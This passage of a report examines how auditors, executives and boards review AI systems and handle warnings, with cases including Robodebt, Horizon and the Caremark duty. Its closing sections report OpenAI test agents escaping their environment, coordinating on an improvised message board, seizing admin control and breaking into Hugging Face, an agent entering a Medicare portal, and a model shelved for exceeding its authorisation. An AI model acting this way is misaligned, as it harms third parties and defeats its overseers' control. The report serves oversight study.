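A Polish example from the same paper shows why auditors should look beyond written rules. Between 2014 and 2019, public employment offices used software to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined the support they received. Advisers were formally allowed to override the software, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. An auditor who checked only the advisers' formal powers would have missed how middle managers restricted their use.

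The EDPS also describes the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks a decision. The second person can review the first person's answer or decide without seeing it. Separate decisions are better for testing quality because the second reviewer cannot copy the first. An auditor can check in the software whether the second reviewer could see the first answer.

### Checklists, experiments and unfinished standards

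Langer, Lazar and Baum compare checklists with tests of reviewers as ways for an organisation to show that it complies with rules on human oversight. Their sample checklist covers whether the organisation has told the overseer about the tendency to trust AI too much, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. Auditors can check these items quickly, and small companies can afford the checks. But an organisation can complete the checklist without knowing whether its reviewers catch errors.

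Longer checklists do not solve this. Article 14 could lead to an endless list of further requirements, such as particular skills or a maximum shift length. Langer and colleagues also point out that nobody has settled how often to repeat the checks.

In an empirical test, overseers would monitor an AI system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions that need overriding. Researchers could also compare different screens, working conditions or types of explanation. Such a test provides direct evidence of whether people can detect errors, but it takes time and expertise in study design. The results may not carry over from hiring to medicine, or hold after a major software update.

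Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by running a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. This would save money, but it could miss the most worrying organisations, because a company with excellent paperwork and inattentive reviewers would clearly pass the checklist and never have to test anyone. It would make more sense to decide when to test based on how much harm a missed error could do. An insurer could use a checklist for an agent that sorts post and require a test for one that refuses claims.

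Without firm standards, organisations can also decide afterwards that whatever they did was the best they could do. An insurer could write down its pass mark before the test, such as catching at least 70% of serious errors with no more than 5% false alarms, so that managers can't lower the standard when they see the results.

Standards bodies have been working on more detailed rules. Langer and colleagues reported in 2025 that the European bodies CEN and CENELEC were still developing a Trustworthiness Framework to guide compliance with human oversight requirements. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) had reached a committee draft of ISO/IEC 42105, which deals with human oversight. The European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties partly because the standards were delayed. Organisations can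 already have their AI management systems certified against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, but the certificate does not include a hit rate for their reviewers.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends limiting what agents can do and defining important points at which a person must approve their actions. It also warns that people may trust an agent too much after it has worked reliably for a while. Choosing the approval points is mainly a job for executives, and an auditor could compare their choices with the steps where the agent has caused harm.

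### Design, operation and detection

Audits are best at finding flaws in the design of a review. An auditor can see from a few documents and interviews that a manager's report does not list products separately, that the threshold for starting an inquiry is too high, or that a reviewer has no power to stop a payment. These findings are useful at every level, and one clear flaw can be enough to justify a change.

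Auditors usually rely on samples to check whether people carry out a review as intended, and samples can easily miss occasional lapses. Suppose a middle manager skips a weekly follow-up five times in a year. An auditor who examines five randomly chosen weeks has a 41% chance of picking at least one of the missed weeks. Examining 15 weeks raises the chance to 83%. Where software records every follow-up, the auditor can check the whole year instead.

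Detection is the hardest to establish. The outdated terms cause eight wrong refusals in every 1,000 claims, so an auditor would have to reinvestigate about 373 random claims to have a 95% chance of finding even one. Within the affected product, 18 claims would be enough, but an auditor who does not know which of the insurer's 20 products is affected would have to check 18 from each, or 360 in total. The EDPS recommends examining more cases where the risk is higher. An auditor could start with products whose refusal rates have changed, which would identify the faulty product in this example. The auditor must also compare each claim with the policy document instead of relying on the agent's summary.

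Unlike finding these wrong refusals, planting errors can give the auditor a hit rate for frontline reviewers and for managers who decide escalated claims.

Executives make too few approvals for an auditor to calculate a meaningful hit rate, so the auditor should trace a single decision in detail. For the claims agent, the auditor could start on the day the product's terms changed and find out who knew the agent was still using the old terms, when that person told the executive, and how long the executive took to restrict the agent. If nobody told the executive, the auditor should examine the rules for reporting changes before judging the executive's attention to detail.

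## Surveys, disclosures and evaluations of boards

An executive who approves an AI system leaves a file, a date and a signature that an auditor can examine, but when directors accept a quarterly report, the only record may be one line in the minutes. Investors and researchers therefore often rely on what companies publish about their boards, such as which committee oversees AI and whether any director has worked with it.

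### Six indicators of a board's review

The table ranks six things an assessor could observe about a board, starting with the one closest to the quality of its review.

| Indicator | Where to find it | How a weak board could still look good |
|---|---|---|
| Whether management acted on what the board asked | System logs, an auditor's retest | It asks only for changes that management had already planned |
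| Questions asked | Observation of meetings, detailed minutes | Directors ask many questions but accept the first answer to each |
| Independence of information | Board papers, direct reports from auditors | The auditor's report is in the papers, but nobody reads it |
| Members' knowledge | Tests, interviews | Directors understand AI in general but not this system |
| Meeting time | Agendas, minutes | Management's presentation fills the time |
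| Committee remit | The committee's written terms of reference | The committee never uses its powers |

This order is a judgement based on how much else has to go right before a fault stops. A committee responsible for AI still needs time, knowledge and reliable figures, and it has to ask a good question. The board's review has worked once management has stopped the wrong refusals.

The lower indicators are more useful for identifying bad boards than good ones. A board that spends no time on its claims agent cannot be reviewing it, but spending 15 minutes a quarter doesn't show that a board is. If an executive presents for ten of those minutes, the remaining five give six directors 50 seconds each for a question and its answer.

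### What directors and companies report

Many surveys of directors come from firms that sell advice to boards. The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 695 directors and senior executives in 56 countries for *Governance of AI* (2025). Of these, 66% thought their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" with AI, down from 79% in the previous edition. The share who said AI was not on the board's agenda fell from 45% to 31%.

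These figures don't measure how well boards review AI. Some respondents were executives rating the people who oversee them, and Deloitte sells services to companies that feel they know too little about AI. The 13-point improvement could mean that directors learned more, or that a year of using chatbots made AI feel familiar. A more useful survey would ask whether the board told management to change or stop an AI system in the past year, and what happened next.

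Company filings have changed even faster. *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025), by the accounting firm EY, examined filings from 80 of the 100 largest US companies.

| What the company disclosed | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is part of the board's oversight of risk | 16% | 48% |
| A director has experience with AI | 26% | 44% |
| A board committee is responsible for AI | 11% | 40% |

Some of these companies probably appointed directors who know about AI, while others may have rewritten the biographies of existing directors. US securities rules define a "financial expert" for audit committees but have no equivalent definition for AI, so a company can count a director who ran a software business or one who took a short course as an AI expert. The first and third rows cover remit, the least direct indicator of review quality.

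In *It Pays to Have a Digitally Savvy Board*, Weill, Apel, Woerner and Banner (2019) studied US-listed companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. They classified 24% of the boards as digitally savvy, and those companies had higher revenue growth and return on assets. But successful companies may find it easier to recruit digitally savvy directors, and a profitable company can still have a board that overlooks faults in its software. The study also predates AI agents.

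Investors can get more detail by talking to companies directly. *Integrating ESG and AI* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) describes a toolkit for investors that includes ten indicators of AI governance. ESG stands for the environmental, social and governance factors that some investors consider alongside profits. CSIRO's Data61, an Australian public research body, and the fund manager Alphinity developed the toolkit together. In 2023 they interviewed 28 companies in eight sectors, with an investor asking about the business and an AI researcher asking about the technology.

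Another 34% of the companies they invited declined, some because they had made little progress with AI and others because the subject was commercially sensitive. The companies that took part were therefore probably better organised than average. To protect sensitive information, the team did not record the interviews, so nobody can check how complete the answers were. Lee and colleagues add that companies seldom publish measurements of how responsibly they use AI, which makes it hard for investors to learn what good practice looks like.

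### Self-rated knowledge and test scores

Deloitte's respondents judged their boards' knowledge without taking a test. In *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025) examined whether such judgements match what people know. They developed the AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS), a test of about 22 minutes with 51 multiple-choice questions on understanding, applying, creating and detecting AI, AI ethics, and generative AI.

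The researchers gave the questions to 514 German-speaking adults, who also rated their own AI literacy. The correlation between test scores and self-ratings was 0.04, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, about 51% of the people who rated themselves above average would also score above average on the test, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

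The test appears to measure AI knowledge. Scores correlated at 0.58 with answers to questions from two other AI knowledge tests and at 0.42 with results on a short technical quiz, and people with a computing background scored higher than the rest.

Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, combined this result with two others from the same research programme:

| Participants | Correlation between self-rating and test |
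|---|---|
| 120 | 0.21 |
| 514 | 0.04 |
| 2,131 | 0.05 |
| Combined estimate | 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156) |

The largest study accounts for 77% of the combined estimate, but its reported correlation and sample size don't fit its reported *p*-value, and the discrepancy is unexplained. Without that study, the estimate would be 0.107, with an interval too wide to be useful. In a separate study of 288 teachers, correlations between specific self-ratings and specific test scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. All these correlations are low, but there are too few studies to establish how strong the link is in general.

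No one validated AICOS on directors. Its participants came from an online panel and had an average age of 33, and older people were underrepresented. Ninety-two worked in the field of administration or management, which does not show how senior they were. Verí's review covers measures tested mainly on students, teachers and general adult samples, and does not identify one validated on directors. Directors may judge their own knowledge more or less accurately than these groups do, so an organisation should not assume that the correlation is the same in its boardroom.

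Even a valid test of directors' knowledge would leave out much of their job. Markus and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge is often only weakly related to behaviour. A director who can explain how a language model works could still fail to ask whether the claims agent's refusals differ between products, while a director with no technical background might ask because an average has misled them before.

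Questions about specific habits may work better than broad self-ratings. Verí describes the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, which asks people how they verify and reflect on AI output. Its developers ran six studies with 1,341 people in total. Higher scorers judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task that used a GPT model. The scale still relies on self-reports, but it asks what people do rather than how much they think they know.

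Boards could also be evaluated with realistic tasks. According to Verí, a task that resembled the job revealed more about applied AI literacy in US Navy robotics training than general tests did. A board version could give directors a page of figures on the claims agent and ask which further figure would help them decide whether the weather caused a rise in refusals. This would be quicker than a full board exercise with a planted fault, but it would test directors individually and not how they work together.

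Verí found no validated test for individuals that covers all the skills needed to supervise an agent. One of those skills is distinguishing an agent's claim that it has finished a job from independent evidence that it did. Directors face the same problem with executives, who may report that they have fixed a fault before anyone outside their department has checked.

### The Caremark duty in Delaware

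Directors of Delaware companies have a legal duty to oversee the business in good faith. It takes its name from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had faced criminal charges over payments to doctors who referred patients. The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that directors can breach the duty in two ways:

- They utterly fail to set up any system for reporting problems to the board.
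- They set one up but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring warning signs they know about.

Either way, shareholders who sue must show bad faith, not just carelessness, and courts dismiss many of these claims before trial. In 2023 a Delaware court held that a similar duty applies to senior officers.

The case of Blue Bell Creameries shows what can count as a breach. Three people died in 2015 after eating the company's ice cream, which was contaminated with listeria. Shareholders alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring management to report on it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the claim go ahead without deciding whether the allegations were true.

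Suppose the insurer with the claims agent is a Delaware company. Its board committee receives a quarterly report, notices that refusals have risen, accepts storms as the explanation and moves on. The directors would very probably have met the duty, because a reporting system exists and they have not knowingly ignored a warning, even though eight customers a day lose money they are owed because of the outdated policy terms.

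A board can meet the Caremark duty and still review badly, though one that breaches it is almost certainly reviewing badly. The duty also gives companies a reason to write minutes with a court in mind. Shareholders usually look for evidence in minutes and board papers, so a record that the directors "discussed AI risk at length" helps the company. An assessor learns almost nothing from that record, because it doesn't include what anyone asked.

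### The White House Accord

A board can do more than the legal minimum if people outside management report to it directly. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, includes this kind of arrangement. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable AI models, should have four layers of control:

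1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

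The fourth layer covers three of the six indicators by giving the committee a remit, information from sources besides management, and responsibility for whether management acts. The external auditor is especially valuable because the committee can compare the auditor's findings with executives' reports. The Accord would do less to ensure that directors understand the findings or have time to question them.

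The Accord is voluntary. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it contains no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and sets no detailed standards for what auditors must test. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text does not specify a single testing method. Two auditors could therefore test different things and both report that a company's controls work.

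CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and representatives of the signatory companies met on 3 December to discuss the next steps. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim for their board committees to meet by then to review compliance.

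This timetable leaves little for the committees to review at first. If a company hires its auditor on December 31 and the committee meets on January 31, the auditor will have had one month to examine very complex software. The committee could also meet before the minimum standards are in place. The directors could still use a first meeting to decide what the auditor should test and which results they want to see.

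The published milestones specify when the committees should meet but include no measure of how well they perform. One possible measure is the share of auditors' findings that the company has actually fixed. Suppose an external auditor reports 20 weaknesses and management later marks 18 as resolved. The auditor retests all 20 and finds only 12 fixed, so management's figure is 90% and the auditor's is 60%. An assessor could then examine whether the committee knew about the gap, how long it took to ask about the six weaknesses wrongly marked as resolved, and whether the company fixed them afterwards.

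Anthropic has disclosed some details of its board because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the company has a safety and risk committee with two members: Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The report does not connect this committee with the Accord. Both members have experience of large organisations, but their careers don't show how they would respond to an auditor's report on a model that had broken into another company's systems.

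Who appoints the directors also affects how independent they are. At Anthropic, an independent trust can elect a majority of the board, while the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on certain other matters. The trust's control exempts the company from some Nasdaq rules. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee for nominations and corporate governance. The Standard notes that she is the chief executive's sister. A senior executive can therefore help nominate people who may later oversee her work, although the trust limits management's control of the board.

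A board's formal authority may also be weaker than it looks. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, he returned, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An assessor who read only the minutes of the first meeting would have concluded that the board could dismiss its chief executive. Assessors therefore need to check again weeks or months later whether management has acted on a board's decision.

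### Self-assessments, observers and minutes

Most large listed companies already evaluate their boards. The New York Stock Exchange requires boards to evaluate themselves at least once a year. The UK Corporate Governance Code asks for an annual review, and expects companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large and medium-sized firms, to use an outside reviewer at least every three years. These reviews cover all of a board's work, so they may include only one question about AI, or none.

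In a self-assessment, directors typically rate statements such as "the board oversees technology risk effectively". Such ratings could be as unreliable as people's ratings of their own AI literacy. Asking for facts would be better. Each director could write down, without consulting the others, the last question the board asked about the claims agent, the answer and anything that changed. If six directors give six different accounts, or nobody remembers a question, the chair learns more from that than from an average score of 4.2 out of 5.

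Outside observers can see things that directors do not report, such as whether the chair cuts off a difficult question. But directors may prepare more thoroughly when watched, an observer who attends one meeting sees only a quarter of the year's reports on the claims agent, and a reviewer who hopes for another contract may soften the criticism. An observer should also read the papers beforehand and look for anything the directors should question. Otherwise, as with the simulated boards, a well-run discussion could earn high marks even if it missed the fault.

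Board minutes cover more meetings than direct observation does, and studying them doesn't affect how directors behave in meetings, provided the directors don't know about the study. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) used minutes to examine 11 Israeli companies in which the government had a substantial stake.

| What the minutes recorded | Share |
|---|---|
| Issues on which the board saw only one option | 99% |
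| Issues on which the board disagreed with the chief executive | 2.5% |
| Issues on which it asked for further information or an update | 8% |
| Issues on which it took an initiative of its own | 8.1% |
| Meetings in which it did at least one of the last three things | 63% |

The disagreement rate is as ambiguous as a frontline reviewer's override rate. Chief executives may also have brought the board only proposals they expected it to accept. The last two rows show that the unit of measurement matters too, because these boards intervened on few of the issues but in most of the meetings.

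The companies were partly state-owned and the study did not concern AI, so its percentages are not targets for other boards. Its method would work for other boards if their minutes were detailed enough. Many companies keep short minutes that list topics and decisions, which would leave out most of the questions. A company that wants to evaluate its board could keep a separate record of each request about AI, the director who made it, the date of the answer and what changed.

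People who read old minutes after a fault has come to light may think it was obvious all along. To reduce this hindsight bias, the company could give an outside reviewer the papers and minutes from eight quarters, two of which contained a fault that nobody found until later. The reviewer would not know which two. If the reviewer also sees nothing suspicious in the papers from those two quarters, the papers probably lacked the information needed to spot the fault. If the reviewer spots the fault quickly, the directors missed something they could have found.

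Tracking what happens to each request for information is more informative than counting questions. Suppose a board makes twelve requests in a year. Management replies to ten, six of the replies contain the figures the directors wanted, and two lead to a change. The four replies without those figures are the first thing to investigate, especially if the directors never asked again.

### Challenging one report on the claims agent

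In the claims example, suppose the board committee's report lists storms as the cause of the rise in refusals from 4% to 4.4%, when the real cause is that outdated terms were applied to one product for half a quarter. The table compares two ways the committee could handle the report.

| Stage | Weak evidence of challenge | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the figures | "Are we comfortable with this increase?" | "How many extra refusals is that, and which products do they come from?" |
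| Testing the explanation | "Was it a bad season for storms?" | "If storms are the cause, did refusals rise on every product that covers storm damage?" |
| Looking for a change | "Has the technology team looked into it?" | "On what date did the rate rise, and what changed that week?" |
| Checking the source | "Is management confident in the data?" | "Has internal audit compared any of these refusals with the policy documents?" |
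| Deciding what to do | "Please keep an eye on it" | An order to stop the refusals on the affected product, with a named person and a deadline |

The directors don't need technical knowledge of AI to ask the stronger questions. The answer to each of those questions could prove the storm explanation wrong, whereas an executive could answer the weaker ones with a few reassuring words.

The answer to the first stronger question nearly identifies the fault. A rise of 0.4 percentage points on 65,000 claims is 260 extra refusals, all from a product that accounts for only 5% of claims. The second answer shows that other products covering storm damage have not changed, and the third points to the week when the insurer changed the policy terms.

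The executive may not have these figures in the meeting. The agent will keep wrongly refusing customers while the committee waits for the figures, so an assessor should record both the question and the deadline for answering it.

Stopping the fault does not help the customers it has already affected. The agent has refused 325 claims on the product since the terms changed, 260 of them wrongly. At 20 minutes per claim, experts could examine all 325 in about 108 hours. The committee could require this review and ask internal audit to confirm that the wrongly refused customers have received their money. It could also ask for the next report to include refusal rates for each product, so that directors don't have to think of requesting them.

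An assessor would then look for evidence outside the boardroom:

- The agent's log shows that refusals on the product stopped, and on which day.
- Payment records show how many of the 260 customers the insurer has paid.
- An auditor's sample shows that the agent now uses the right terms.
- The next board report contains the figures for each product.

If the minutes record excellent questions but the refusals continued according to the log, the committee detected the problem but lacked the influence to stop it. If the refusals stopped before the meeting because a middle manager had found the fault, the committee should not get the credit.

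Asking the same questions would be good review even if they led to no change. Suppose refusals had risen on the days of the storms for every product that covers storm damage, and internal audit had found the sampled refusals correct. The committee would then be right to accept management's explanation. An assessor who rewarded only objections would mark the committee down, and would encourage directors to object when they had no reason to.

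## Inquiries and case reports on review across several levels

Some of the most detailed evidence on how executives and boards handle warnings comes from inquiries into failures. An inquiry can trace one warning over years, from the person who first noticed a fault to the people with the power to stop it. Public inquiries can also question witnesses under oath and demand emails, drafts and legal advice that routine audits rarely collect.

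### Five questions about a warning

To reconstruct a review, an inquiry has to establish what each person knew at the time. Five questions cover most of this work. The table applies them to the claims agent, assuming the fault with the outdated policy terms had lasted a year.

| Question | Where to find the answer | Claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| What warning existed? | Alerts, complaints, legal advice, test results | One product's refusal rate jumped from 4% to 20% |
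| Who received it? | Distribution lists, meeting papers, access logs | The middle manager, but neither the executive nor the board committee |
| What could they understand? | The document as it looked that day, the reader's training | The manager saw the rate but did not know that the terms had changed |
| What did they ask? | Emails, minutes, requests for advice | Whether the week had been stormy |
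| What did they change? | Orders, system logs, payments | Nothing, until a customer complained to the regulator |

An inquiry's answer to one question limits what it can learn from the next. If directors never received a warning, the inquiry cannot assess whether they understood it and has to find out who kept it from them.

Public inquiries take a lot of work. The Australian government produced more than 958,000 documents for the Robodebt inquiry, and 115 witnesses gave evidence, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) heard 298 witnesses over 226 days and shared about 2.28 million pages with its main participants. Few organisations could do this much for an ordinary fault, but an internal auditor could trace a single warning through a few dozen emails.

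### Robodebt and the legal advice of November 2014

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that used automated checks to claim back welfare payments. Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the Department of Human Services (DHS) took their yearly earnings from tax records and spread them evenly over 26 fortnights, a method called income averaging.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. Averaging made it look as though they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they had no work, so the department could demand repayment of benefits they had been entitled to. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. The Federal Court had already put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, for about 433,000 people, when it approved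 a class action settlement in 2021.

*Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an article in the Australian legal magazine LSJ, reports that the Department of Social Services (DSS) asked lawyers for advice on the proposal before the scheme started. They replied in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found no evidence that DSS passed this advice on to DHS at the time.

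Middle managers at DHS had doubts too. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, describes how an assistant director, Tenille Collins, objected in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts. A director, Jason Ryman, shared her reservations but felt time pressure to push it forward.

A short version of the legal warning reached Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services. The blog North Coast Voices reproduces the commission's finding that he knew the proposal relied on averaging and that DSS had advised that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet reversed this position without explanation. The commission concluded that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. Morrison, who later became prime minister, has rejected the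 findings against him.

Government departments have no board of directors, so Cabinet was the closest equivalent. Its members were in the same position as directors whose board papers leave out the fault.

DHS sought legal advice three times in 2015 but never explicitly asked whether averaging was lawful, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. An assessor who only counted the requests for advice might have concluded that the department was being careful.

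Later warnings had no more effect. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reports that Mark Gladman, a former deputy general counsel at DHS, told the commission he had raised concerns in 2017. In September that year, when people were already questioning whether averaging was lawful, DSS lawyers sought advice to justify it, according to Neilson (2023), in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*. As APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, recounts, the government faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but kept the scheme going until November 2019, which was five years after the first legal advice.

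Several lawyers and middle managers would therefore have scored well on a test of spotting the fault, but they lacked the influence to stop it. Some people who had that influence did not ask the obvious question. The Australian Government has accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. It would need to follow a later warning through the same departments to find out whether anything has improved.

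### Horizon and the advice of July 2013

The UK Post Office used a system called Horizon to record sales and cash at its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts the number of sub-postmasters wrongfully prosecuted at about 1,000.

Volume 1 of the inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, mainly covers the harm to these people and their compensation. The chair, Sir Wyn Williams, also concluded in it that a number of senior people at the Post Office knew, or at least should have known, that the older version of Horizon could make errors.

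In July 2026, the website of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry still had only one volume of its report, which does not trace who told whom. According to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026), people facing criticism have a right to respond before publication, and this process was not due to end before 31 August. The account below therefore relies on documents and testimony, and the inquiry may yet reject some of the testimony.

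On 15 July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister at a law firm that handled prosecutions for the Post Office, advised the Post Office in writing about an expert witness. The witness was an engineer at Fujitsu, which built and ran Horizon. Clarke concluded that the engineer had known about faults in Horizon and had not disclosed them in his evidence, so the Post Office should not use him again. The advice cast doubt on past convictions as well as future cases. The engineer later told the inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him.

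The advice went to the Post Office's in-house lawyers, who had the training to understand it. Paula Vennells, the chief executive, and Alice Perkins, the chair of the board, told the inquiry that they did not see it at the time.

The board did have a weaker warning. A week earlier, the forensic accountants Second Sight had reported two software faults that affected 76 branches, but said they had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems. The directors discussed this report on 16 July, the day after the date on Clarke's advice. The minutes record their well-founded concern that the Post Office might face claims of wrongful prosecution. Susan Crichton, the company's general counsel and the person best placed to answer their questions, told the inquiry that she had waited outside the boardroom while Vennells presented her paper.

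The Post Office stopped using the engineer as a witness and had outside lawyers review past prosecutions. But convicted sub-postmasters did not learn of Clarke's advice until appeal proceedings in 2020. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021.

Companies often restrict who sees legal advice to keep it confidential, which can also keep it from directors. An assessor could ask a company's lawyers for a list of all advice from the past two years that cast doubt on an automated system, then check whether each item appeared in the board's papers.

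### Hugging Face and the warnings before July 2026

OpenAI tests the hacking skills of its models by having agents attack practice targets in a closed environment. In July 2026, some of these agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside a software store. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

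In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several earlier warnings.

| Date | Warning | Who received it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used the message board, and some agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team | The leaders who handled the 5 July incident still did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the board | On-call staff | They advised that the test did not need to stop |
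| 5 July | The software store had crashed, and agents had taken administrator control of it | Incident responders and their leaders | They took the store offline and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Incident responders | They began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

On-call staff knew about the message board on 27 June, but eight days later it was still not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Those leaders therefore dealt with damaged software instead of the larger problem, which was that agents were cooperating without permission. Rebuilding the store happened to wipe the board, but agents had set up a new one by 8 July, the day after tests resumed.

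OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It adds that this kind of behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. That may help explain why teams each understood part of the problem.

OpenAI also needed outside information to work out what had happened. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer, to check whether its own data was safe. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that they were already cancelled. This was on 20 July, 55 days after the earliest date OpenAI gives for agents getting internet access.

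The response on 19 July shows why any measure of such review should include speed. Between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The five-hour delay let the agents get deeper into the company's systems, whereas an insurer that took as long to stop a claims agent might wrongly refuse a few more customers.

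Once OpenAI understood the scope of the problem, teams reported regularly to executives. By 25 July the company had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It is now writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must join the response and who can pause or restart work. It could test these rules by giving responders a disguised version of the June alert among several harmless ones and recording which they escalate.

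Most of this evidence concerns frontline staff and the people who lead incident response, whose rank OpenAI does not give. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, and the board's Safety and Security Committee have overseen the investigation and the changes. It does not mention either body in its account of the weeks before the attack, so readers cannot judge from that account whether they could have caught the problem sooner.

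The independent report cannot fill this gap. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at events from 7 to 13 July. Their agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned changes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although the investigators state that, apart from the removals they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Outsiders therefore have independent evidence of what the agents did, but must rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of how its managers acted. METR, the research organisation where two of the three investigators work, has called for independent investigations of root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

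### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and accessed non-public figures. OpenAI says the agent reached no personal health records. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), the company learned of this in August, when the Hugging Face attack led it to review past training incidents. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address.

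The delay lasted 84 days. OpenAI noticed after 44 to 74 days, depending on the exact date in August. It then took the remaining 10 to 40 days to tell anyone in the government. Better monitoring would shorten the first period, while the second depends on how staff and executives respond to what they already know.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the second part to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October. He said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. They seem to have understood what the agent had done but not how a government would see it. An executive with public affairs experience might have recognised this at once, so it would be useful to ask when the first such person heard about the breach.

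Kwon apologised and said OpenAI now notifies anyone affected even before it fully understands an incident. The company also monitors models in real time during tests. He said OpenAI had told New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. This is much faster than 84 days, but it is a single case from a time when the company was under intense scrutiny.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

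A warning can also lead to a decision that prevents harm. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI has said publicly who is supposed to do what in such a decision. The Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's abilities and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety rules, the leaders decide whether to accept them. The Safety and Security Committee oversees the process for the board, which can reverse a decision. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release.

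These roles do not establish what happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. At least four explanations would fit the public facts:

- Safety staff found the problem, the advisory group recommended against release and executives agreed.
- Executives cancelled the release before any formal recommendation, because regulators and the press were already watching the company.
- Executives wanted to go ahead and the board committee stopped them.
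- The model was also commercially disappointing, which made it easier to give up.

The first explanation, if true, would be good evidence that review works at the executive level, and the third would be good evidence that it works at the board level. If the second is true, the company might have released the same model in a quieter month. To choose between them, an investigator would need dated copies of the test results, the advisory group's written recommendation, the release plans from before and after that recommendation, and the committee's papers. Outsiders can answer only the first and last of the five questions with any confidence.

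They also cannot tell whether the decision was correct, because nobody will see how the model would have behaved in public use.

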